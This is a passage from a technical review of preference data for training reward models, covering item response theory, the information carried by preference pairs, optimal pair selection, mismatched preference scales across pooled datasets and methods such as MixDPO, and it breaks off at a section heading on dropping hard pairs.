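The synthetic dataset comes closest to testing how clear the difference between two answers needs to be, but it also differed in other ways. It had 9,453 pairs instead of about 61,000, every pair was about one of the test topics, and a single model wrote all the answers. The mixture also had no second objective for the clear pairs to crowd out. A fairer test of the value gap would use the same prompts and writer and vary only how strongly the two answers disagree.

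HH-RLHF contains two objectives, but they differ in more than difficulty. Harmlessness is arguably easier to learn, but it also has far fewer pairs and calls for refusals where helpfulness calls for compliance. Bai and colleagues varied the proportions, which changes the amount of data for both objectives at once. Their summarization result suggests that conflict matters more than mixing, because adding a dataset that didn't conflict with the others did not hurt performance. But they did not compare an easy and a hard dataset with the same degree of conflict.

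None of these studies varies the difficulty of the pairs while holding the value, the amount of data and the degree of conflict fixed. The mixed runs of AutoMixAlign, a method that adjusts the weight of each dataset during training, are more useful as evidence about the remedy than about the cause. Isolating difficulty would require building an easy and a hard version of the same objective and mixing each with the same second dataset. The crossed experiment proposed in the section on calibration is built around this comparison.

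## Which comparisons carry the most information, according to psychometrics and statistics?

Training experiments have not isolated the effect of difficulty, but we can use statistics to answer the narrower question of how much one more label on a given pair would tell us about what people value. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have worked on a similar problem in exams since the 1950s. A maths question doesn't show which pupils are better at maths if all of them answer it correctly or none of them can.

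### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A raw exam score depends on which questions were in the exam. Item response theory estimates the ability of each person separately from the properties of each question (an "item"), so examiners can compare people who answered different questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, credit the foundations to a book by Georg Rasch from 1960 and one by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick from 1968. The most useful version here is the two-parameter logistic model. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces it to Lord's work of 1952, which used the normal curve. Allan Birnbaum set out the logistic form in *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter of the 1968 book. The chance of a correct response is

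$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a$ determines how sharply that chance changes around that point. The Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) gives the example of three questions with discriminations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6. People one unit above the difficulty answer them correctly 92%, 82% and 65% of the time, and people one unit below do so 8%, 18% and 35% of the time.

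Rasch's model is the special case in which all questions have the same discrimination. Birnbaum doubted that real exams fit it. In five language tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between success on a question and the total score averaged about 0.5, but it varied between questions roughly five times as much as sampling error would explain. But allowing for these differences does not always help much. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied a two-parameter model to language models, treating the models' answers as the pupils and marking criteria as the questions. Letting discrimination vary improved their predictions of which criteria an answer would meet by only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

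### How much one response reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely a response pins down an unknown quantity. For a person's ability in the two-parameter model, it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, a question that the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives 0.25 units of information, while one with a 95% chance gives only 0.0475. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. To reach a standard error of 0.5, an examiner needs 16 questions of the first kind or 85 of the second.

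Lucky guesses reduce the information further. In Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), a fairly hard question gives 0.34 units of information about a person of average ability. If someone who doesn't know the answer has a 20% chance of guessing it, the same question gives 0.14 units.

Adaptive tests use this formula to pick the next question for each person. Yazdani and colleagues used the same idea to decide which criteria an AI judge should check. A model trained by their method with half the usual number of checks scored within 0.1 points of one trained by a standard method with all of them. When their method also used every check, the model scored 1.7 points above the standard one, so the skipped checks probably contained some information.

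### From exam questions to pairs of answers

Louis Thurstone had described comparisons in a similar way in 1927. In his account, each object makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal curve, and people choose whichever object makes the stronger impression at the time. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model uses the logistic curve instead, which hardly matters in practice because, after rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01.

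The Bradley-Terry model has the same form as Rasch's formula, with one answer's score replacing the person's ability and the other answer's score replacing the question's difficulty. An exam can be seen as a series of contests between a person and the questions, much as a preference pair is a contest between two answers.

The analogy is imperfect in three ways. An exam measures the person who responds, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater and so assumes that all raters would choose with the same probabilities. An examiner knows the correct response in advance, while the label is often the only evidence of which answer in a pair is better. An exam question may get thousands of responses, but most answers in preference data appear in one pair with one label. That is too little data to estimate each answer's score separately, so a reward model has to estimate the weights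 of features that many answers share.

Discrimination also means something different for comparisons. It describes how consistently choices follow the underlying difference between two answers, and data from a single pair are not enough to separate this consistency from the size of the difference. If 92% of raters prefer the same answer, they may be careless raters judging a large difference or careful raters judging a small one.

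Discrimination was close to zero in a study of AI-generated music. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played pairs of songs to 308 listeners and asked which one came from an AI. Listeners could also answer that both did, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell. Only 34% of responses were correct, and the average discrimination was 0.016 for randomly paired songs and 0.024 for similar ones. At 0.016, one more unit of ability raises the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.4 percentage points, and a response carries about 1/4,000 as much information about the listener as one to a well-matched question with a discrimination of 1.

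These estimates are compatible with some listeners hearing a difference. Among responses that named one song in a similar pair, 66% were correct. Listeners with more than ten years of musical practice did better in a separate analysis, so ability did vary. The discrimination estimates are probably unreliable because each listener gave only four responses, and Figueiredo and colleagues preferred the other analysis.

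### Why near-ties and obvious pairs both teach little

Suppose two answers differ in only one feature, such as accuracy. The better answer has $\Delta$ more of it, and people give that feature weight $w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better answer with probability $P = \sigma(w\Delta)$, where the unknown quantity is now $w$.

Let $y$ be 1 if the rater picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to $w$ is $\Delta(y - P)$. Its average is zero at the true weight, and its variance is the Fisher information:

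$$I(w) = \Delta^2 P(1-P)$$

A larger difference therefore makes the choice depend more on the weight, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the information in the label. If the answers don't differ at all, the label contains no information about $w$, even though the outcome is as uncertain as it can be.

The most informative difference maximizes $x^2\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, where $x = w\Delta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x \tanh(x/2) = 2$, so $x$ is about 2.4. At that point, about 92% of raters choose the better answer. The table shows the case $w = 1$.

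| Difference Δ | Raters who choose the better answer | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

In this model, a label carries at least half the maximum information as long as between 75% and 99% of raters would choose the better answer, so comparisons don't need to hit the optimum exactly. Near-ties and very obvious pairs fall outside that range and provide little information.

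Careless labeling removes the most information from obvious pairs. If 5% of labels are flipped at random and the analyst knows this rate, the most informative difference falls to about 2. The information at a difference of 6 drops from 0.09 to less than 0.004, while at 0.5 it drops only from 0.06 to 0.05. When nearly everyone agrees, estimates of the weight's size depend on the rare dissenting votes, and mistakes soon outnumber genuine dissent.

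The best pairs for measuring a weight are therefore different from the best pairs for scoring individual answers. If only one answer's score is unknown, the comparison's information about that score is $P(1-P)$, as in Rasch's model, so a near-tie is the best comparison.

### Several features at once

Answers usually differ in more than one feature. $P$ then depends on the difference in total score, but the information about each feature's weight still depends on the difference in that feature. The most informative pairs differ strongly in their features but have similar total scores.

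For example, suppose helpfulness and harmlessness both have a weight of 1. If one answer is 3 units more helpful and the other is 3 units more harmless, their total scores are equal, so raters split evenly. A label then gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 units of information about either weight if the other is known. If one answer is instead 3 units better on both features, 99.8% of raters prefer it, and a label gives only 0.02 units of information.

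A dataset also needs pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because trade-offs like these show the difference between two weights but not their overall size. If the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness both rose by the same amount, raters would still split evenly on the first pair. A mixture of separate safety and correctness datasets may instead have too few pairs that trade one value against the other.

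### Designing the set of comparisons

Optimal design is the statistical study of which measurements to make when their number is limited. With several features, the information from a pair is a matrix, $P(1-P)\,\delta\delta^\top$, where $P$ is the probability that the first item is preferred and $\delta$ is the vector of feature differences. A D-optimal design picks the set of pairs whose summed matrix has the largest determinant, which minimizes the volume of the joint uncertainty region for the weights. A set of pairs that differ only in the same feature does badly by this criterion, however informative each pair is alone.

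The best design depends on $P$, which depends on the weights being estimated. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which analyses choices between economic options, proposes solving this problem by collecting a pilot sample and using its estimates to design a second wave.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies D-optimal design to reward models, using the vectors that enter the scoring layer as features. The length of $\delta$ is then the representation distance, and a pair's total information is the squared distance times $P(1-P)$. In the earlier worked example, the safety and correctness pairs have distances of 4 and 1, so when raters are equally divided on both, a label on the safety pair carries 16 times as much information. The stronger influence of distant pairs is therefore not simply a flaw in training. But the safety label is informative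 only about weights along the safety pair's difference vector, and if the two pairs' difference vectors are at right angles, it gives no information about correctness.

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for selecting pairs to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and answers from three language models. After each round of labels, they retrained the reward model and used it to choose the next pairs. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the D-optimal rules ranked new answers better, and more stably, than those trained on the pairs nearest to 50:50 or those with the widest predicted gap. Because the labels came from existing reward models, the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work when human labelers disagree or make mistakes.

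Some errors in the estimated weights hardly affect which answers a language model writes, so a better estimate does not necessarily make a better model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore weight each direction of uncertainty by how much an error in that direction would change the trained model's behaviour. They prove that, up to constants, the resulting criterion gives both an upper and a lower limit on how far a DPO model falls short of the best possible one. In simulations with a known reward, their design reduced this shortfall by 4 to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method. It also beat arbitrary selection in DPO runs on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

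Their criterion leaves out the factor $P(1-P)$, presumably because they assume bounded scores, which keep the factor above some minimum and let a constant absorb it. Omitting it is harmless when scores are close, as in one of their simulations, but it means the criterion does not rank obvious pairs lower.

There is little evidence yet on how far such designs can be trusted for large networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that they often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied the quality of these approximations for deep networks. The formulas also treat the features as fixed, although they change during training.

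### When every rater agrees

If all raters choose the better answer, the data cannot determine the weight. Raising $w$ always makes unanimous votes more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite value, a problem statisticians call separation. With a difference of 6 and a weight of 1, a hundred votes would be unanimous about 78% of the time. With a difference of 2.4 and the same weight, they would be unanimous only about 0.02% of the time.

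The music study seems to contain an example of separation. Every pair had exactly one AI song, so "both", "neither" and "can't tell" were always wrong. In the regression, the baseline was −24 and the effect of naming one song was +22, both with enormous uncertainty. Figueiredo and colleagues don't discuss separation, but estimates this large and uncertain are typical signs of it.

Separation occurs in preference data whenever some feature predicts every label, even if each pair has only one label. A missing reasoning section nearly did this in the CantoneseLLM run. The feature's estimated weight then depends on when training stops or on how strongly the developer penalizes large weights, so the huge reward gaps in that run are not a measure of how strongly people prefer one answer. Similarly, a set of very obvious safety pairs can show that people prefer refusals to harmful answers, but it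 gives little information about how much helpfulness they would give up for a small gain in safety.

### Choosing pairs adaptively can inflate reliability

Schools and exam boards have tried adaptive comparative judgement, which Alastair Pollitt developed for marking pupils' work. Teachers see two essays at a time and pick the better one. Software then estimates a score for each essay and pairs essays with similar scores, because those comparisons are the most informative for scoring individual essays. Published reliability coefficients, which estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality, were often above 0.9.

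Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed in 2015 that part of this reliability can be an artefact. In his simulations, adaptive pairing produced high coefficients even when the judges chose at random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck gets a high score, and the software then pairs it mostly with other high-scoring essays. It wins about half of those comparisons, which seems to confirm its score, and it rarely meets the lower-scoring essays that might beat it. Chance differences from the early rounds therefore persist and raise the coefficient as if they were differences in quality.

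A developer who uses a reward model to select its own training pairs runs a similar risk if they also evaluate the model on those pairs. A separate test set of randomly chosen pairs avoids the problem.

### Information per label is not progress per training step

Fisher information describes how precise the final estimate can be, given enough labels and complete training. A training step depends instead on the model's current error. If the true weight is 1 and the model's current estimate is $\hat{w}$, the negative gradient from a pair, averaged over its possible labels, is $\Delta(\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\hat{w}\Delta))$.

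| Difference Δ | Information per label | Push at ŵ = 0 | Push at ŵ = 0.5 | Push at ŵ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 2.99 | 0.27 | 0.012 |

At the start of training, the most obvious pair has three times as much effect on the weight as the most informative pair, although its label carries only a fifth of the information. By the time the estimate reaches 0.5, the more informative pair has the larger effect. Near the true weight, a pair's effect is approximately its information times the remaining error. Obvious pairs can therefore dominate a short training run while providing poor evidence of how much a value should count.

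Which of the two quantities matters also depends on what is limited. Information per label helps a developer decide which pairs to send to paid annotators. If the labels already exist, computing time is more likely to be the limit, and a pair with little information may still be worth including early in training. Multiplying the loss on a close pair, as NormBT does, makes the updates from that pair larger without making its label more informative.

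In practice, a developer does not know a pair's $\Delta$ or $w$ and has to estimate their product from votes or ratings. The same difference in quality may get 92% agreement from careful experts and 70% from hurried crowdworkers, so an agreement rate from one dataset may not mean the same thing in another.

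## Can preference strengths from different datasets be put on one scale?

A reward gap reflects both how much raters care about the difference between two answers and how consistently they judge it. If datasets differ in either respect, a model can learn every gap exactly and still give one objective too little weight. With longer training, a model can catch up on a subtle objective, but even unlimited data and training would not remove the bias from mismatched datasets.

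### Two explanations for the same votes

To separate the two influences, write $a$ for the raters' discrimination and $d$ for the underlying difference between two answers. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

$$P = \sigma(a\,d)$$

Halving $a$ and doubling $d$ leaves the probability unchanged, so choices can determine only the product $a\,d$. The ordinary reward gap estimates that product.

Suppose dataset A teaches harmlessness and dataset B teaches correctness. Raters choose the better answer in a typical pair 95% of the time in A and 65% in B. The fitted gaps are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, a ratio of 4.8.

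The raters' choices fit two explanations perfectly. B's raters may care as much about correctness as A's raters do about harmlessness, but often overlook errors. In that case, if A's raters have a discrimination of 1, B's raters have a discrimination of 0.21, and the underlying difference is 2.94 in both datasets. Alternatively, both groups may judge equally well, and the differences in B may matter less to people.

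When the two objectives conflict, the right model depends on which explanation is true. If one answer to a prompt has the typical advantage in harmlessness and another has the typical advantage in correctness, a single reward that adds up such advantages puts the harmless answer ahead by 2.32. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1, that lead multiplies the odds of the harmless answer over the correct one by about 10. This is the right result if people care less about the differences in B. If they care equally about both, the answers should tie, and the reward undervalues correctness almost fivefold.

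Consumer choice researchers have long known that two datasets can give weights of different sizes even if the underlying preferences are identical, because noisier choices shrink all the weights. Swait and Louviere (1993) warn of this in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* and propose a test for such differences in scale. If accuracy and brevity have weights of 2 and 1 in one dataset, weights of 1 and 0.5 in the other could reflect a difference in scale alone, but weights of 1 and 2 could not.

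If one group's estimated weights are all half the size of another's, that group could be choosing more randomly, or it could care half as much about everything. More elaborate models of the same choices can't distinguish these explanations. Some let the scale vary randomly from person to person, but Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that these models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions of weights. They suggest that the explanations could be separated when a second kind of measurement also depends on the scale.

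### Majority votes and AI judges

How a dataset turns votes into labels also changes the gaps. Many datasets keep only the majority choice, which is more consistent than individual raters' choices. The table shows the effect on the two typical pairs if raters vote independently.

| Votes per label | A: labels for the better answer | A: gap | B: labels for the better answer | B: gap | Ratio of gaps |
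|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.9 | 65% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 6.8 | 76% | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 25 | almost 100% | 24 | 94% | 2.7 | 8.8 |

If A's labels came from single raters and B's from majorities of 25, the ratio would be only 1.1. The developer could get almost any ratio by changing the number of votes per label, even though the raters and their preferences stay the same.

An AI judge that runs without random sampling always gives the same pair the same label, however small the difference it detects, so its labels contain little information about how close the pair was. If it picks the better answer in 99% of similar pairs, the fitted gap is 4.6, over seven times the gap for B's single human raters. A developer who pools UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, with HelpSteer2, which people rated, may therefore give more weight to whatever GPT-4 judged consistently. The judge's numerical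 ratings would preserve some information about preference strength, but on their own scale.

### Linking two scales

Testing agencies face a similar ambiguity when two groups of pupils take different exams. If the second group scores lower, its exam may have been harder or its pupils weaker. Agencies often resolve this by including some of the same questions, called common items, in both exams. In the two-parameter model, the ability scales from two exams can differ in zero point and unit size. Agencies can convert one scale into the other by comparing the common items' estimated difficulties on each.

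Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them, so a developer needs only the ratio between the two datasets' units. The developer can estimate it from anchor pairs, which both groups of raters judge. Suppose the typical anchor pair has a gap of 2.0 among A's raters (88% agreement) and 0.5 among B's raters (62%). B's raters then have a quarter of the discrimination of A's. Multiplying B's gaps by four raises its typical gap from 0.62 to 2.5, which reduces the ratio of A's typical gap to B's from 4.8 to 1.2.

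The estimate needs many votes. With a hundred votes from B's raters on one anchor pair, the gap of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2. Averaging the gap over twenty pairs with a hundred votes each reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

A statistical model can also estimate each rater's discrimination together with the scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts a reliability parameter for each rater inside the logistic function. The parameter is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who systematically picks the worse answer. The method works because different raters judge the same items. Doubling all scores and halving all reliabilities would fit the data equally well, so the paper fixes the overall scale by convention. If two datasets share neither answers nor raters, each scale has to be fixed separately, and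 the labels don't show how the two scales relate. Even the direction of a scale can be ambiguous. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that in an earlier model of this type, reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged.

Linking through anchor pairs assumes that raters are as consistent on the anchors as on the rest of their dataset. Mathematicians might judge proofs carefully but rush through anchor pairs about harmlessness. Their anchor ratings would then make them look unreliable, and the correction would overstate how strongly they prefer correct proofs.

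Having the same people label samples from both datasets keeps differences in how careful the original raters were from affecting the comparison. But a person may still recognize an insult more reliably than a faulty proof. If these shared raters agree less about the proofs, the errors may be hard to see, or people may not mind them much.

Common items must also work the same way in both groups. Psychometricians check this by testing for differential item functioning, meaning that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. A maths question about baseball, for example, may be easier for pupils who know the game. To detect this, psychometricians often compare the groups' success rates on the item among people with similar total scores.

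A developer can first estimate the overall ratio between the two scales and then look for anchor pairs that don't fit it. If B's raters have a quarter of the discrimination of A's, a pair with a gap of 2.0 in A should have a gap of about 0.5 in B. A gap of −0.5 would mean that most of B's raters prefer the other answer, which lower consistency can't explain. The developer should remove such a pair from the anchors and investigate the disagreement. The check assumes that the two groups have the same underlying preferences on most anchor pairs. If B's raters care less about everything in the anchor set, no pair stands out, and the correction treats their weaker preferences as inconsistency.

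Strict equating also requires two tests to measure the same ability. Common items can put two arithmetic exams on one scale, but they can't show how many points of arithmetic are worth one point of reading. Anchor pairs can likewise correct for differences between groups of raters without determining how much correctness a given gain in harmlessness is worth.

### Pairs that trade one value against another

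To find that exchange rate, raters need to compare an answer that is better on one value with an answer that is better on the other. If the first answer is $x$ units more harmless and the second is $y$ units more correct, the chance of choosing the first is

$$P = \sigma\big(a\,(w_A x - w_B y)\big)$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights that people give to harmlessness and correctness. Raters split evenly when $w_A x = w_B y$, whatever their discrimination. Careless raters make the votes change more gradually around this point but don't move it. If votes split evenly when one answer is one unit more harmless and the other is two units more correct, a unit of harmlessness is worth two units of correctness.

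Asking raters to choose between an answer with dataset A's typical advantage and one with dataset B's can distinguish between the two explanations of the original votes. If the raters care equally about both advantages, they should split evenly. If B's differences matter less to them and they judge as consistently as dataset A's raters, about 91% should choose the more harmless answer. A habit of favouring longer answers, or whichever appears first, could still shift the result.

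Psychologists' forced-choice questionnaires ask people to compare statements about different traits, such as whether "I manage to relax easily" or "I am careful over detail" describes them better. Traditional scoring gives points to the traits whose statements people choose. Everyone's points add up to the same total, so nobody can score above average on every trait.

The model in Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, avoids this problem by building on Thurstone's account of comparisons. The appeal of a statement to a respondent is the sum of a fixed part, a part that depends on one trait, and random variation. For statement $i$ about trait $\eta_1$ and statement $k$ about trait $\eta_2$, this gives

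$$P(i \succ k) = \Phi\left(\frac{c + \lambda_i \eta_1 - \lambda_k \eta_2}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $c$ is the difference in fixed appeal, the $\lambda$s show how strongly each statement depends on its trait, and the $\psi^2$s are the variances of the random parts. With pairs of statements, the choices can't determine these variances, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set them by convention. If people rank three or four statements at a time, the model needs a convention for only one variance per group of statements.

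The researchers simulated 1,000 respondents who chose between statements about two traits. When every statement described a high level of its trait, the estimated and true trait scores correlated at only about 0.6 for unrelated traits, and at 0.35 for positively correlated ones. Doubling the number of statements hardly helped. These choices show which trait is stronger, but not whether both are high or both are low. Similarly, trade-offs between harmlessness and correctness leave the overall size of the two weights unknown. When half the pairs paired a statement describing a high level of one trait with one describing a low level of the other, the correlation rose to about 0.87, and to 0.92 with twice as many statements.

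The simulated choices followed the model exactly, so real questionnaires may do worse. Even under these ideal conditions, a poor design could look more reliable than it was. In a simulation with five traits and statements ranked three at a time, using only statements about high levels of a trait gave an estimated reliability of 0.87, while the actual reliability was about 0.75.

Choices between answers to the same prompt don't show which prompts matter most. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model from such choices alone. Their proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts. Two people can agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would give identical labels but want different models.

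The proof assumes choices without noise. The Bradley-Terry model does infer strength from noisy choices, but only from how consistently people choose. A trivial preference and a vital one can therefore get the same reward gap if people choose equally consistently in both cases, as in the earlier example of silly jokes and a recipe for poison.

### What one reward learns from pooled preferences

When a developer pools datasets, the reward model's input usually doesn't include who labelled a pair or which objective they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between all possible pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, which is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule.

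The rule can ignore strong preferences held by a minority. In one of their examples, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the others, whose time it wastes. Including it has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if users only vote on whether to include it, 80% vote against it, and the reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

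Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Pooled datasets whose raters differ in consistency generally don't meet this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from choices affected by hidden context, so collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem.

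They tested the effect of pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, using jailbreak prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. As Bai and colleagues suggested, a reward model can often infer from an ordinary prompt which standard applies. A jailbreak makes this harder because it disguises a harmful request or gives the model a reason to comply.

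The pooled result doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched preference scales, because the two objectives in HH-RLHF also have unequal amounts of data and may differ in difficulty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the pooled data. The drop is a sign that information is missing. Another version, which ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the predicted range, reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method is more cautious where the objectives disagree, but it doesn't show how much helpfulness raters would trade for harmlessness.

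### Treating preference strength as a distribution

The preference-strength method, which Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, introduced in January 2026, tries to learn about strength from ordinary labels. DPO uses one fixed value of $\beta$ for all pairs. The preference-strength method instead treats $\beta$ as a random quantity with a distribution $p$ that it learns along with the language model. The loss on a pair is

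$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p}\left[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap before multiplication by $\beta$. One variant uses a lognormal distribution and approximates the average with 16 random samples, and the other uses a Gamma distribution and computes the average from a formula. They add about 2% and 10% to the training time.

The distribution is the same for every pair, whoever labelled it, so the method cannot account for dataset B's raters being less consistent than dataset A's. It applies the same modified loss to all pairs, which gives less influence to those the model ranks firmly against the label. With the Gamma variant's starting settings, a pair with an implicit reward gap of −5.5 under ordinary DPO has about a quarter of its usual gradient. This should help with wrong labels, but it would also weaken the signal from correctly labelled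 pairs that are very hard for the model.

Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 raters and includes prompts about values and controversial topics. Community Alignment has 3,196 raters from several cultures, though the experiments used only its English examples. Anthropic HH (the same data as HH-RLHF) has about 115 raters and served as a more uniform comparison. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

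| Dataset | Model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| | Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| | Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| | Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The abstract's 11.2-point gain comes from the Gamma variant on PRISM with Pythia. The same variant lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The lognormal variant did at least as well as DPO in all six comparisons, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant.

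The paper's appendix makes even these gains uncertain. For what appears to be the same comparison on PRISM with Pythia, it gives 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the Gamma variant, a gain of only 5.3 points. On Anthropic HH with Pythia, the lognormal variant is 2.4 points better than DPO in the main results and 4.3 points worse in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

The learned variance of $\beta$ fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. But wrong labels or conflicting tastes could also widen the learned distribution, and Hess and Rose's argument applies here. The method assumes that all raters share one notion of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

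### Evidence beyond the choice

If choices alone can't separate consistency from importance, developers can collect other evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated later, reworded or shown with the answers in a different order. Repeating questions can show whether a 65% agreement rate arises because raters hold different settled views or because each rater's choices vary. If every rater has a 65% chance of picking the better answer each time, they will repeat their choice only about 55% of the time. If they repeat it 95% of the time, most of them have settled views that differ. But a low repeat rate doesn't show whether raters can't see the difference between the answers or don't care about it.

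The paper also suggests multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score. This limits the influence of careless raters but doesn't correct the scale. If all of B's raters get the same low weight, the best-fitting gap for their typical pair is still 0.62, and the pair has even less influence on the parameters it shares with A. To correct the scale, the reliability has to multiply the gap inside the logistic function, as in the model by Shejole and colleagues. With a reliability of 0.21, B's fitted gap then rises to 2.94.

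Response times can add information about preference strength because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the boundary for one of the answers. With the settings in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), increasing the reward gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the better answer only from 95% to 99.8%, but cuts the average decision time by 45%. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times help most when preferences are strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that a linear model's estimation error can grow exponentially with reward size when it uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response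 times.

Response times can help distinguish a hasty rater from one with a weak preference, because haste moves the boundaries closer together while a weak preference slows the accumulation of evidence. But the model still measures the speed of accumulation relative to the random fluctuations, so a rater who cares a lot but perceives the difference poorly can look like one who cares little but perceives it clearly. Recorded times also include reading time, which is longer for long answers.

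To avoid comparing response times between raters, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by time only within a group, such as those by one rater. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. If two datasets have different raters, though, it never directly compares preference strengths between the datasets.

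Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers about importance directly. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs and said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The payments were hypothetical, and they reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary choice.

In a small test, the researchers asked labelers which of two models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the stated amounts in the full dataset produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained with DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the model did better where people cared more. On pairs that differed only in style, it did worse than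 the DPO model (55.6% against 66.7%).

To make the amounts comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This is reasonable if all the labelers judge similar pairs. But if one group judged harmlessness and another judged correctness, the division would give both sets of amounts the same spread and remove a real difference in how much the two values matter.

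## Should hard pairs be dropped, kept or trained differently?

Choosing among existing pairs takes only computing time, without the extra labels needed to measure preference strength. Gao and colleagues drop the hardest pairs, while Qi, Xu and Jin, in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, train almost entirely on them. Pang and colleagues keep every pair but use a different loss for the hard ones. All three report better chat models than ordinary DPO produces, so either they mean different pairs by "hard" or something else explains part of the gains.

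### Dropping the hardest pairs

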